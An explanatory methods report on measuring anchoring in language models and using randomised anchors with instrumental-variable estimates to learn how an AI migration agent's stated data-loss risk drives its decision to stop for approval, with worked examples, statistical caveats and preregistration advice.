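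Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce anchoring. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to think carefully left the share of anchored questions at 38%, but making it work out a standard for its answer before answering halved the share to 19%. This suggests that an anchor will be a weaker instrument for an agent that reasons at length before stating a risk.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured anchoring in six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, using prompts modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment. The study calculated each model's average answer from the probabilities it assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than by sampling answers. The average typically shifted by 7.17 points between anchors of 10 and 65, an anchoring index of 0.13. In the original experiment, people's median estimate was 25% with the anchor of 10 and 45% with the anchor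 of 65, an index of 0.36.

Valencia-Clavijo treats this comparison as descriptive only, because the people answered one question and the models answered five different ones. The models are also very old. But the method is useful for pilot studies, because it gives the whole distribution of answers without running the model hundreds of times. It does require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

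### Confidence matters more than accuracy

Owusu and Feldman investigated what makes a model resist an anchor. They took 50 questions and their anchors from a public collection of human experiments, and tested six versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each question and calculated the probability of each of nine possible answers. For Gandhi's age at death, the anchors were 64 and 79, and the possible answers ranged from one to the other.

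Anchors moved more confident models less, where confidence is the probability a model gave its favourite answer when there was no anchor. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the share of probability that the anchor moved between answers was about 0.04 lower. After controlling for confidence, there was no detectable effect of accuracy, so a model that was confidently wrong resisted the anchor about as well as one that was confidently right.

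Part of this relationship may be arithmetic. A model converts internal scores into probabilities, and the same change in a score moves a probability near 50% much more than one near 100%. With two possible answers, a change that lowers an answer's probability from 50% to 27% would lower it from 95% only to 87%. The anchor could therefore shift the scores of a confident model and an uncertain one equally, but affect the confident model's answers less.

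In ABCD, the migration agent can't look up the true risk of losing data, because the company may not exist. Even so, an anchor will probably move the agent very little if it is confident that the risk is, say, 25%.

Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors had more influence than low ones. In the versions trained to follow instructions, 78–86% of the shifts after a high anchor were towards it, compared with 50–64% after a low anchor. A rate of 50% means that a low anchor was as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. However, their analysis doesn't adjust for how far each anchor was from the model's unanchored answer, and the donation experiment shows how much that distance can matter.

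Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, converted 100 questions from the same collection to multiple choice. Their control prompts kept the slot machine sentence but replaced the number with a row of Xs, so any difference came from the number. They reported each shift as a share of the range of possible answers. If that range runs from the low anchor to the high one, adding the two shifts gives a rough anchoring index. The index is about 0.34 for the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 7B and 0.25 for the base version, but less than 0.1 for both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The low anchor had more influence than the high one on the instruction-following Llama, so high anchors don't always have the stronger effect.

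### Random numbers and numbers from a source

Newer models seem to distinguish irrelevant numbers from ones that might be informative. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models 50 factual questions, with anchors set at the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Others presented the same number as coming from a reliable reference source. Jhang also recorded each model's answers without an anchor and calculated the index from logarithms.

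| Model | Index, random number | Index, "reliable" number | Share of pilot answers the model already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 15% |

The results for the last two models are too imprecise to interpret. The index for Qwen3 8B with random numbers could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2. One reason is that the anchors were close together, so calculating the index means dividing by a small number. If, by chance, a model's answer is twice as high after one anchor as after the other, its index for that question changes by about 0.85.

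Random anchors had almost no effect on the commercial models on average. But these models could already answer many of the questions, and an anchor shouldn't shift an answer the model already has. If GPT-6.1 Sol could answer 80% of the main questions, as it could in the pilot, and had an index of 0.4 on the rest, its overall index would be 0.08, which is within the margin of error of Jhang's result. So on questions it can't answer, GPT-6.1 Sol could be as easy to anchor as people are. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives 0.12, which is just outside the margin of error.

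When given "reliable" numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 apparently deferred to the source on some questions that they could have answered correctly. If GPT-6.1 Sol had kept every answer it knew and copied the source only on the rest, its index would have been about 0.2, less than half of what Jhang found.

ABCD's comparison question falls between Jhang's two types of prompt because it gives no source for its number. If the question shifts the migration agent's belief, the agent may only be taking the number as a hint. A researcher could test this by running the pilot with and without a sentence explaining that the number is random.

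Other research on capable models is mixed. Jhang cites Takenami and colleagues, who found less anchoring in reasoning models that negotiated prices, and Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models still showed anchoring when told to ignore the anchor. Jhang also cites AnchorBench (2026), a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

### How much the answer depends on the test

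The differences between these studies are not surprising, because one researcher can produce almost any result by changing the details of the test. Vaccaro (2026) demonstrated this in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* by running an anchoring test in 2,430 ways. The versions combined nine models, five questions, three distances between the anchors, two rules for handling outliers, three system prompt conditions (a human persona, an incentive or no system prompt) and three ways of presenting the anchor (in a comparison question, as part of the text or as an incidental detail).

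The index ranged from below zero to above one, and Vaccaro puts the usual human range at 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could therefore choose combinations that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring, and each choice would be easy to defend on its own. They could even pick three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring and present this as evidence that the result is robust.

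Vaccaro stresses that the exercise is an illustration and takes no position on whether models are anchored. The range also exaggerates how much freedom a researcher has. With 2,430 results, a few will be extreme by chance, and half of the results differ from the other half only in how they treat outliers. Some of the variation must come from the five questions, and a researcher who reports all five isn't hiding anything. The results show that an index from one setup is a poor guide to the index in another, but not that anchoring in models is arbitrary. For example, GPT-4o's 0.34 in Huang and colleagues' test is of very little use for predicting how far a 60% anchor would move its estimate of data loss.

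Vaccaro recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. For experiments on models, she wants them to specify the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the settings and how they will treat refusals. Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make the problem worse, because researchers can easily try hundreds of versions and report only one. Anyone can rerun the published version, but this won't reveal the versions that failed.

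A researcher could also search for a version that works and then preregister it. Vaccaro's template therefore asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, though she admits that researchers could lie. Jhang's study shows how preregistration can help an honest researcher. Jhang decided in advance not to treat a model's anchoring results as a formal test if the model could already answer too many of the questions correctly. This rule applied to GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini, so Jhang reports their results as descriptive.

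### What a fair comparison with people needs

| Respondents | How the anchor appeared | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| People, recession | Comparison question | 0.10 and 0.23 |
| People, donations | Comparison question | 0.37 to 0.42, using logarithms |
| People, African nations in the UN | Number on a wheel, then a comparison question | 0.36 |
| 11 models, Huang and colleagues | Comparison question | 0.28 to 0.62, ignoring signs |
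| Six small models, Valencia-Clavijo | Random number, then a comparison question | 0.13 |
| Four small models, Owusu and colleagues | Number on a slot machine | Roughly 0.08 to 0.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Jhang | Random number, then a comparison question | −0.03 to 0.04, using logarithms |
| The same models, Jhang | Number from a "reliable" source | 0.01 to 0.49, using logarithms |
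| Nine models, Vaccaro | Three different ways | Below 0 to above 1 |

In the table, recent models appear less anchored than people when the prompt makes clear that the number is random. But none of these researchers tested people and models with the same procedure. A fair comparison would need the same questions and anchors for both, because the human index varies from 0.10 to 0.42 in the ABCD experiments.

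Models and people would also need to answer on the same scale. In a small pilot by Jhang, a pair of irrelevant anchors moved GPT-4o mini's estimates 3.27 percentage points apart on a scale of 0 to 100, but only the equivalent of 0.87 points apart on a scale of 0 to 13. Each condition had just four problems, so these figures are very uncertain. Multiple-choice answers cause a more obvious problem, because if the options run from the low anchor to the high one, a model can't answer outside that range, whereas a person who writes down a number can.

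Both comparisons would need an unanchored group to show what people and models usually answer. Without it, a researcher may choose anchors that are extreme for people but close to the model's usual answer, or the reverse.

The questions must be ones the model can't already answer. Most people don't know how many fjords Norway has, so comparing them with a model that does would mostly measure the difference in knowledge. Huang and colleagues tried to exclude questions their models knew, but six of the ten questions in Jhang's pilot came from their collection, and newer models knew most of the answers in that pilot. Questions about invented situations avoid this problem because the model has no answer to memorise. Anchors may therefore move a model's estimate of the risk in a fictional migration more than they moved the commercial models in Jhang's study, but none of these studies tested a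 judgement of that kind.

Finally, the researcher should calculate the index the same way for people and models, keeping its sign. The amount of variation in their answers will still mean different things. Asking 1,000 people captures differences in knowledge and temperament, while running one model 1,000 times is more like asking one person 1,000 times and erasing their memory after each answer.

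Owusu and Feldman had much of what they needed for a fair comparison, because people had already answered their questions with the same anchors. But they replaced the original procedures with the slot machine sentence and nine fixed answers, and they measured total movement in probability instead of the anchoring index. A simple next step would be to give a current model the questions in their original form.

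### Why a similar index does not mean a similar mechanism

Even if a model and a group of people had the same index, the anchor could affect them differently. Suppose the migration agent normally states a risk of 25%. With an index of 0.4, it might move 40% of the way to the anchor in every run, stating 39% after the high anchor and 17% after the low one. Or it might repeat the anchor in 40% of runs and state 25% in the rest, which would give the same averages.

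This difference affects decisions. If an agent stops whenever it thinks the risk is above 30%, the first kind always stops after the high anchor, while the second stops in only 40% of runs. A researcher should therefore look at the whole distribution of estimates and check how often the agent repeats the anchor exactly.

Studies of models' internals also give little reason to assume that anchoring works the same way in models and people. Huang and colleagues disrupted Llama 3.1 8B's processing of ten questions, then restored parts of it to see which parts affected the answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the first half of the network's layers. The model's own answer to the comparison question had hardly any effect. The selective accessibility theory attributes anchoring in people to the facts they recall while making the comparison, and Huang and colleagues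 suggest this theory only as a partial analogy for models.

Owusu and colleagues traced which connections between a model's components carry the anchor's influence. In Llama these were mostly in the earlier layers, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later ones. Within each model, high and low anchors worked through very similar connections. So two models can respond to anchors in the same direction but process them in different parts of the network. Training a model to follow instructions left the general location of these connections unchanged but altered which ones mattered most.

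Owusu and Feldman point out that people, like models, are easier to anchor when they are less confident. But this would be true of any system that gives more weight to outside numbers when it is unsure, including one that sensibly treats them as evidence. Models have also learned from text written by people, which includes anchored judgements and descriptions of anchoring experiments. Valencia-Clavijo therefore left the original question about African nations out of the main results, because a model might reproduce the famous answers from memory, or recognise the experiment and correct for the anchor.

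### How long an anchor lasts

The ABCD follow-up found that anchoring in people fades over days. With a model, the anchor stays in the context, the text the model can read as it writes each word, and is unchanged even if the same conversation resumes a week later. A new conversation won't include the anchor unless the researcher adds it again or the system carries over notes from the first.

An anchor that remains in the context may still lose influence. The migration agent might read thousands of lines of server logs between the question about data loss and its decision. Researchers can test this effect by varying the amount of text between the anchor and the final question. Long-running agents also often summarise earlier text to save space, and the summary might omit the anchor but keep the agent's estimate.

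Researchers who ask for the belief and the decision in separate conversations have to put the same comparison question in both. Otherwise the anchor will move the stated belief, but the agent will make the decision without having seen it.

### Piloting anchors on a model

The pilot should start by showing the model the same scenario as in the main experiment, but without an anchor, and collecting perhaps 100 estimates with the same model version, system prompt and reasoning settings. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these estimates are reasonable first anchors, following the ABCD advice. If they are 10% and 45%, the researcher could also try wider pairs such as 5% and 60% or 2% and 80%.

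The researcher should then compare each anchored group with the unanchored one. If both anchors work, the low one lowers the estimate and the high one raises it. If only the high anchor works, the researcher can compare it with no anchor, but then only one group will have been asked a comparison question. Using a second high anchor, or a low one that has no effect, as the control avoids this difference.

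The pilot also shows how many runs the main experiment needs. With n runs for each anchor, a difference of Δ between the average estimates and a standard deviation of s within each group, the F-statistic is approximately

F ≈ nΔ² / (2s²).

Suppose anchors of 10% and 80% have an index of only 0.04, so Δ is 2.8 percentage points. If the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points, 100 runs per anchor give an F-statistic of about 16, which is above the conventional minimum of 10. A weak anchor can therefore be enough if the agent's estimates vary little between runs.

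But a high F-statistic is not enough for a model, because a researcher can raise it by adding runs. With 10,000 runs for each anchor, even a shift of a quarter of a point would produce a high F-statistic. A shift that small is unlikely to change many decisions, and a tiny direct effect of the anchor on the decision could outweigh the effect of the shift. The researcher should also set a minimum size for the shift and choose scenarios where a shift of that size could take the agent past the point at which it stops.

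Choosing the best of many anchors or wordings makes its effect look larger than it is. If a researcher tries 20 wordings that have no effect, and chance typically shifts each result by about 2 points, the best one will still appear to move the belief by almost 4 points on average. The researcher should therefore measure the first stage again with new runs and exclude the pilot runs from the final analysis.

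Vaccaro's template allows a pilot if the researcher specifies in advance how its results will determine the next stage. For the migration agent, the rule could be to use the narrowest pair of anchors that moves the average estimate by at least ten points, and to abandon anchoring if no pair does. The researcher should apply this rule before looking at how the anchors affect decisions, so that they can't pick the pair that produces the result they want. If no pair passes, one of the other truthful manipulations, such as a real difference in the server's error rate, is more likely to move the agent's belief.

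## Calculating the effect from randomised prompts

Once a pilot has found anchors that move the migration agent's stated risk, the researcher can run the main experiment. The figures in this example are invented. The researcher writes 50 scenarios, each with a different migration ticket, and runs each 20 times with a 5% anchor and 20 times with a 60% anchor. In every run, the agent answers the comparison question, states its own estimate of the risk of data loss, and then either stops for approval or proceeds.

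| | 5% anchor | 60% anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated risk | 18% | 30% | 12 points |
| Share of runs that stop | 34% | 43% | 9 points |

The 12-point difference in stated risk is the first stage. The 9-point difference in the share of runs that stop is the reduced form, which is the anchor's total effect on the decision. Dividing 9 by 12 gives the Wald estimate, 0.75. If the anchor affects decisions only through the belief, each extra percentage point of stated risk raises the share of runs that stop by 0.75 percentage points.

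### Why the division works

As before, D is 1 if the agent stops and 0 if it proceeds. Let B be the stated risk, and suppose that

D = β₀ + β₁B + ε,

where β₁ is the effect of the belief and ε covers everything else that affects the decision, such as the ticket's wording. Averaging this equation within each anchor group and subtracting one from the other gives

difference in D = β₁ × (difference in B) + (difference in ε).

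Random assignment makes the other influences equal in the two groups on average, and the exclusion restriction means the anchor does not change them. The last term is therefore zero apart from chance, and dividing by the difference in B leaves β₁.

Two-stage least squares reaches the same answer with two regressions. The researcher predicts the stated risk from the anchor, then regresses the decision on that prediction. With two anchors, the prediction can only be 18% or 30%, so the second regression fits a line through two points and its slope is again 9/12. The method is more useful with three or more groups. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues used it in their second round, where some people saw no anchor. Running the two regressions by hand gives the right slope but the wrong standard error, so it is better to use software written for two-stage least squares.

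The estimate isn't quite unbiased, although Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues call it that. Its denominator is the first stage, which can be close to zero by chance, so the estimate is occasionally enormous and has no well-defined average. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, therefore study its median, which shifts towards the ordinary regression result when the first stage is weak. The shift is negligible when the first stage is strong.

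### Why ordinary regression gives the wrong answer

An ordinary regression of decisions on stated risks has the slope

β₁ + cov(B, ε) / var(B).

The second term is the bias. Suppose the true effect is 0.75, and half of the tickets mention "irreplaceable customer records". The phrase raises the agent's risk estimate by 10 points and, separately, its chance of stopping by 30 points. If other differences between tickets give the estimates a standard deviation of 15 points, the bias is 75/250, or 0.3, and the regression gives 1.05.

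Noise in the stated number has the opposite effect. If each report also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, var(B) rises from 250 to 350 and the slope falls to exactly 0.75. This slope is correct only because two biases happen to cancel, which the researcher could not detect from the regression output.

The Wald estimate avoids both errors. The phrase is equally common in the two groups because every ticket appears in both, and random errors in the reports average out within each group. Systematic misreporting still biases the estimate. If the agent always states double its internal assessment, a 12-point shift in its reports reflects a 6-point shift in the assessment, and the effect per point of assessment is 1.5 instead of 0.75.

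### The four assumptions

| Assumption | What it means for the migration agent | Can the researcher check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Nothing about a run influences which anchor it gets | Yes, because the researcher controls the assignment |
| A real first stage | The anchor changes the average stated risk | Yes, from the stated risks |
| Exclusion | The anchor changes decisions only by changing the belief | Not directly, although some tests can reveal violations |
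| Monotonicity | The 60% anchor doesn't lower the stated risk on any ticket | Partly, by comparing the groups ticket by ticket |

Random assignment is easy to arrange with a model, but discarding runs afterwards can spoil it. Models sometimes refuse to give a number, or give one that software can't read. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which they could read all 16 of a model's answers, which for Llama 3.1 70B left 63% of the werewolf cases. In an anchoring experiment, such a rule could bias the result. Suppose the agent gives no number in 5% of runs with the 60% anchor, and stops in every one of those runs. Dropping them lowers the stopping rate in that group from 43% to 40%, and if the mean stated risk stays at 30%, the slope falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Calculating the reduced form from all the runs avoids this bias, and is possible because the reduced form requires only the decisions.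 The researcher should also alternate between the anchors while collecting data, in case the provider updates the model partway through.

Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, set out what exclusion requires when the treatment is information. An emotional reaction to the information violates exclusion only if it affects decisions directly, not just through beliefs. The decision must also depend on only one feature of the belief, or the treatment must change only one such feature. If the ticket is about an event that either happens or doesn't, its probability fully describes the agent's belief. But data loss comes in degrees, and the 60% anchor could also make the agent expect more records to be lost. The figure of 0.75 would then combine the effect of the change in probability with the effect of the change in expected severity.

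If monotonicity fails, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose the 60% anchor raises the stated risk by 12 points on two-thirds of the tickets, where each point raises the stopping rate by 0.5 points. On the other third, it lowers the stated risk by 12 points, and each point raises the stopping rate by 2 points. The average stated risk then rises by 4 points while the average stopping rate falls by 4, so the Wald estimate is −1, even though a higher stated risk makes the agent more likely to stop on every ticket.

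Small reversals have little effect on the estimate. If the stated risk falls by 4 points on five of the 50 tickets and the average shift across all 50 is still 12 points, those five have a combined weight of about −3%. If the stated risk seems to move the wrong way on some tickets, a researcher can run them again to check whether the reversal was due to chance. Any decision to exclude tickets should be based only on the stated risks in these extra runs, because excluding tickets after seeing the decisions would let the researcher choose the result.

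### Which scenarios the estimate describes

Even when all four assumptions hold, 0.75 may not be the average effect across the 50 tickets. Vilfort and Zhang show that the estimate weights each respondent by how far the treatment moves their belief. For the migration agent, if the anchor moves the stated risk by 20 points on one ticket and by 4 points on another, the first ticket counts five times as much as the second. Tickets on which the anchor doesn't change the stated risk don't count at all.

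Suppose the belief rises by 20 points on half of the tickets, where the slope is 0.6, and by 4 points on the other half, where the slope is 1.5. The average belief rises by 12 points and the average stopping rate by 9, as in the example, so the Wald estimate is 0.75. The simple average of the two slopes is 1.05.

This pattern seems to be common in people. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) reports that information often shifts beliefs more for people whose beliefs matter less to their decisions, so standard estimates are too low. The paper's alternative estimator recovers the average effect, but for experiments that compare two pieces of information, it assumes people update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. That assumption is hard to defend for an anchor, which gives no evidence to update on.

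The weights can change the estimates considerably. Vilfort and Zhang reanalysed a study of German workers' beliefs about the wages they could earn elsewhere, and for one outcome a different weighting raised the estimate by 30–40%. They also reanalysed an experiment in which the control group received no information and the original specification allowed negative weights. Removing the negative weights cut three of the estimates to between one-third and two-thirds of their former size. Comparing a high anchor with a low one avoids negative weights if monotonicity holds.

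A survey researcher never sees how far the anchors would move any one respondent. The migration agent, however, can take every ticket in both groups, so the researcher can measure how far the anchors move the stated risk on each ticket, and therefore how much weight each ticket gets. A separate slope for each ticket would be too unstable to rely on where the stated risk barely moves, so the researcher can instead use separate runs to sort the tickets by how far their stated risk moves, then calculate one slope for the half that moves most and another for the rest.

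### Runs are not participants

The experiment's 2,000 runs provide less information than 2,000 people would. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, a 2025 guide to such experiments, calls it pseudoreplication to analyse a model's individual responses as if they came from independent participants. The researcher learns nothing about other tickets by repeating the same one, however many times.

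*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes, however, that answers from fresh conversations with the same prompt may well be independent draws from one model's distribution of outputs. The right standard error therefore depends on which tickets the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. For these 50 tickets alone, the runs can serve as the independent units, and the interval around 0.75 is about 0.40 to 1.10. For migration tickets in general, the tickets are the units, and the interval is wider.

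The simplest way to treat tickets as the units is to calculate, for each ticket, how much more risk the agent stated with the 60% anchor and how much more often it stopped. This gives 50 pairs of numbers. Comparing within tickets removes the variation that comes from some tickets being more alarming than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same kind of paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, because it removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty.

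Paraphrases of a ticket don't count as new tickets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how training changes models' behaviour, groups each prompt with its paraphrases and everything the model wrote in response, so the 195 prompts in its main set count as 75 independent units. Without such grouping, the standard error can be too small. In Miller's example, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

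Several answers drawn from one stretch of reasoning also overlap. Smolin and Wilder sampled five stretches of reasoning about each case and five probability reports after each stretch. A standard formula for the loss of information, which *GYROval* (2026) uses for model evaluations, is

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. With ρ at about 0.5 and n at 5, the design effect is 3, so the 25 reports on a case are worth only about eight independent ones.

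Fifty tickets is close to the minimum, since *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual methods for clustered data need about 50 clusters. With only 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. This makes it hard to generalise across models, because few studies test 50 of them. An experiment on one model supports conclusions about that model on similar tickets. Reporting separate slopes for six models is more informative than averaging them into a claim about language models.

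### The interval around the estimate

Suppose that across the 50 tickets, the differences in stated risk have a standard deviation of 10 points and the differences in stopping rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. Dividing each by √50 gives standard errors of 1.4 and 2.8 points. The first-stage effect of 12 points is about 8.5 standard errors from zero, and squaring this gives an F-statistic of 72.

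The 95% interval for the reduced form is 9 ± 5.5 points. Dividing both ends by 12 gives a range for the slope of 0.29 to 1.21, but this treats the first stage as exactly 12 when it is also an estimate. Angrist and Kolesár give the full standard error, which for this design is

s / (√n × first stage),

where n is the number of tickets and s is the standard deviation, across tickets, of the difference in stopping minus 0.75 times the difference in stated risk. The result depends on whether the agent's stopping rate rises most on the tickets where its stated risk rises most.

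| Method | If the two differences are uncorrelated | If their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring error in the first stage | 0.29 to 1.21 | 0.29 to 1.21 |
| Full standard error | 0.26 to 1.24 | 0.35 to 1.15 |
| Anderson-Rubin | 0.28 to 1.30 | 0.32 to 1.15 |

Accounting for the extra error can therefore make the interval narrower, because some of the variation in stopping comes from variation in belief. With a first stage this strong, the choice of method hardly matters. All of these intervals contain only positive effects, ranging from modest to very large.

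The Anderson-Rubin method is safer when the first stage is weak. To test a slope of 0.5, for example, the researcher subtracts 0.5 times the stated risk from the decision in every run. If the slope is 0.5 and exclusion holds, the remainder should have the same average in both groups. The interval contains every slope that passes this test. Testing a slope of zero requires no subtraction, so it only compares the groups' stopping rates. A researcher who wants to know whether the belief has any effect can therefore test the reduced form and ignore the first stage.

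### When the first stage is weak

The anchors may be too weak in practice, since random numbers barely moved the commercial models in Jhang's study. With an anchoring index of 0.04, switching from the 5% anchor to the 60% anchor would raise the stated risk by only 2.2 percentage points. If the standard deviations stayed the same, the F-statistic would be 2.4. The Anderson-Rubin interval would then contain every possible slope, because the data could not rule any out.

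*Instrumental Variables* (2014), a review of the field, explains that confidence intervals based on the usual standard errors can miss the true value too often in such cases, and that if the true first stage is zero, the estimate's distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean. The rule that the F-statistic should exceed 10 is meant to prevent these problems.

Economists disagree about what is wrong with this rule. *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (2020) argues that it is too lenient, because the usual intervals can still have the wrong coverage when F exceeds 10, whereas Anderson-Rubin intervals have correct coverage however weak the instrument is. Angrist and Kolesár think that the usual intervals are generally fine in studies with one instrument, and that screening studies by their F makes inference less reliable.

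Screening can select the experiments in which chance has reintroduced confounding. Suppose the anchors hardly affect the agent. The experiment will then pass the threshold only if the runs with the 60% anchor by chance include more reasoning about, say, missing backups. That reasoning raises the stated risk, but it also makes the agent stop for reasons other than the stated risk. Selecting anchors in a pilot is safe as long as the final analysis uses only new runs.

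Angrist and Kolesár's confidence in the usual intervals depends on endogeneity, their term for the correlation between chance errors in the first stage and the part of the outcome that the belief doesn't explain. If its absolute value is below 0.76, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them less than 10% of the time, however weak the instrument. In three well-known economic studies, it was never above 0.47. They admit that three examples prove little. None of the studies involved a model whose reasoning produces both the belief and the decision. In the migration example, the absolute value of endogeneity would be about 0.35 if the two differences were uncorrelated and about 0.14 if their correlation were 0.5.

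The most sensible policy is to report the Anderson-Rubin interval whatever the F-statistic. At the 95% level, this interval is finite whenever F is above about 3.84. ABCD's first recession experiment had an F-statistic of 4.96, so its interval would have been very wide but finite. Angrist and Kolesár also recommend checking that the first stage has the expected sign, which roughly halves the median bias and barely changes the coverage of the usual intervals.

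### Yes-or-no decisions

The Wald estimate needs no adjustment when the outcome is a decision to stop or proceed, because the average of a 0/1 variable is a proportion. Putting the predicted belief from the first stage into a logistic regression, a common model for such outcomes, doesn't generally give the causal effect. The difference in proportions is also easier to interpret and needs fewer assumptions.

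On any one ticket, the agent may have a sharp threshold, so that raising its stated risk from 29% to 31% changes its decision but raising it from 10% to 28% does not. A slope of 0.75 therefore doesn't show that the agent becomes slightly more cautious with every point. The 9-point rise in stopping could come from a small increase on every ticket, or from four or five tickets on which the agent switches from never stopping to always stopping. A plot of the 50 differences would show which is closer to the truth.

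The slope also describes only the change as the average stated risk moves from 18% to 30%. Applying it to a fall from 25% to 5% would predict that the agent stops 15 percentage points less often, but much of that range is below 18%, the lowest average in the experiment. If the agent's threshold for stopping is usually about 10%, its stopping rate could fall by far more.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues concede that the method isn't suited to answers on an ordered scale of phrases. The same problem arises if the researcher records the migration agent's refusing, abstaining and asking for approval as separate choices. These choices aren't evenly spaced steps, so it is better to estimate the effect on each with its own yes-or-no variable.

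### Sample size

Miller's formula for planning an evaluation also works here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the 5% level, the researcher needs

n = 7.85 × (SD / δ)²

tickets, where SD is the standard deviation of the differences in stopping rates. For a 9-point difference and a standard deviation of 20 points, the answer is 39, so 50 tickets are enough. But if the true slope were 0.3, the anchors would raise the stopping rate by only 3.6 points, and an experiment with 50 tickets would detect this only about a quarter of the time. A null result from that experiment would be very weak evidence that the belief has no effect. Narrowing the interval to 0.75 ± 0.2 would take about 270 tickets.

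Adding tickets reduces the standard error more than adding runs per anchor. With 20 runs per anchor, chance variation between runs accounts for at most 59% of the variance of the differences in stopping rates. Doubling the runs per anchor would therefore cut the standard error by at most 16%, and unlimited runs would cut it by at most 36%. Doubling the tickets instead requires the same total number of runs and cuts the standard error by 29%.

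Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because the variation can reappear between questions. He imagines a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At a temperature of zero, each chance is rounded to 0 or 100%, which triples the variance between questions. Similarly, if an agent stops in 40% of runs with one anchor and 48% with the other, at a temperature of zero it would never stop in either group, and the researcher would miss the effect on that ticket.

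### Preregistering the analysis

Fixing the number of tickets in advance prevents a researcher from adding more until the interval excludes zero. The plan should also state the rule for handling refusals and failed runs, because that rule can determine the result, as the example with missing numbers showed. It should name the slope as the main result and state how the researcher will calculate its interval.

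Vaccaro accepts that any single version of an experiment is arbitrary, so she proposes registering several versions and a rule for combining them. For the migration agent, the researcher could write three wordings of the comparison question and commit to reporting all three slopes and their average. If the slope is 0.75 with one wording and 0.1 with the other two, readers need to know about the difference, which may suggest that the first wording affects decisions directly.

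### Correcting noise with repeated answers

Researchers sometimes use a second measurement as an instrument for the first. If the agent states the risk of each ticket in two separate conversations, the random errors in the two answers are unrelated, so using one answer as an instrument for the other removes the effect of noise.

Espinal Maya (2026) applied this to models' ratings of jobs in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 18,796 work tasks for how much generative AI could help with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated a fifth of the same tasks. Espinal Maya then estimated how the ratings relate to wages. The coefficient rose from 0.080 to 0.100 when Sonnet's ratings were used as an instrument for Haiku's, which suggests that noise in Haiku's ratings had lowered the first estimate.

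The correction requires the two models' errors to be independent, which is doubtful here. Haiku's ratings correlated at 0.77 with Sonnet's but only 0.41 with GPT-4o mini's. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. But two models from one family may agree partly because they make the same mistakes, and the method can't remove an error that both ratings share.

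Removing noise does not remove confounding. The one coefficient that Espinal Maya estimated both ways was 0.041 with the second model's ratings and 0.234 with a conventional instrument, although the paper calls the corrected results consistent with those from the conventional instrument. In the example with the "irreplaceable" phrase, correcting for noise makes the estimate worse. Ordinary regression gave the true slope of 0.75 because noise and confounding happened to cancel out. With a second report as the instrument, the estimate rises to 1.05, because the phrase affects both reports and only a randomised instrument removes its influence.

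### Has anyone done this with a model?

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that uses a randomised instrument to estimate how a model's stated belief affects its decisions. One may exist elsewhere, but the method doesn't seem to be common.

Researchers have used instruments to study other properties of language models. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) uses two-stage least squares to estimate how a document's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, affects the relevance score it receives from search systems built on language models. The instrument is whether a person or a language model wrote the document. The paper concludes that these systems overrate documents with low perplexity. Exclusion is questionable here because text written by a model may differ from human text in clarity or structure as well as in perplexity.

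Kumaran and colleagues studied the most similar question, but they used mediation analysis. They changed a model's activations and divided the resulting effect on abstaining into a part that passed through the model's confidence, a part that passed through its policy for acting on confidence, and a remaining direct effect.

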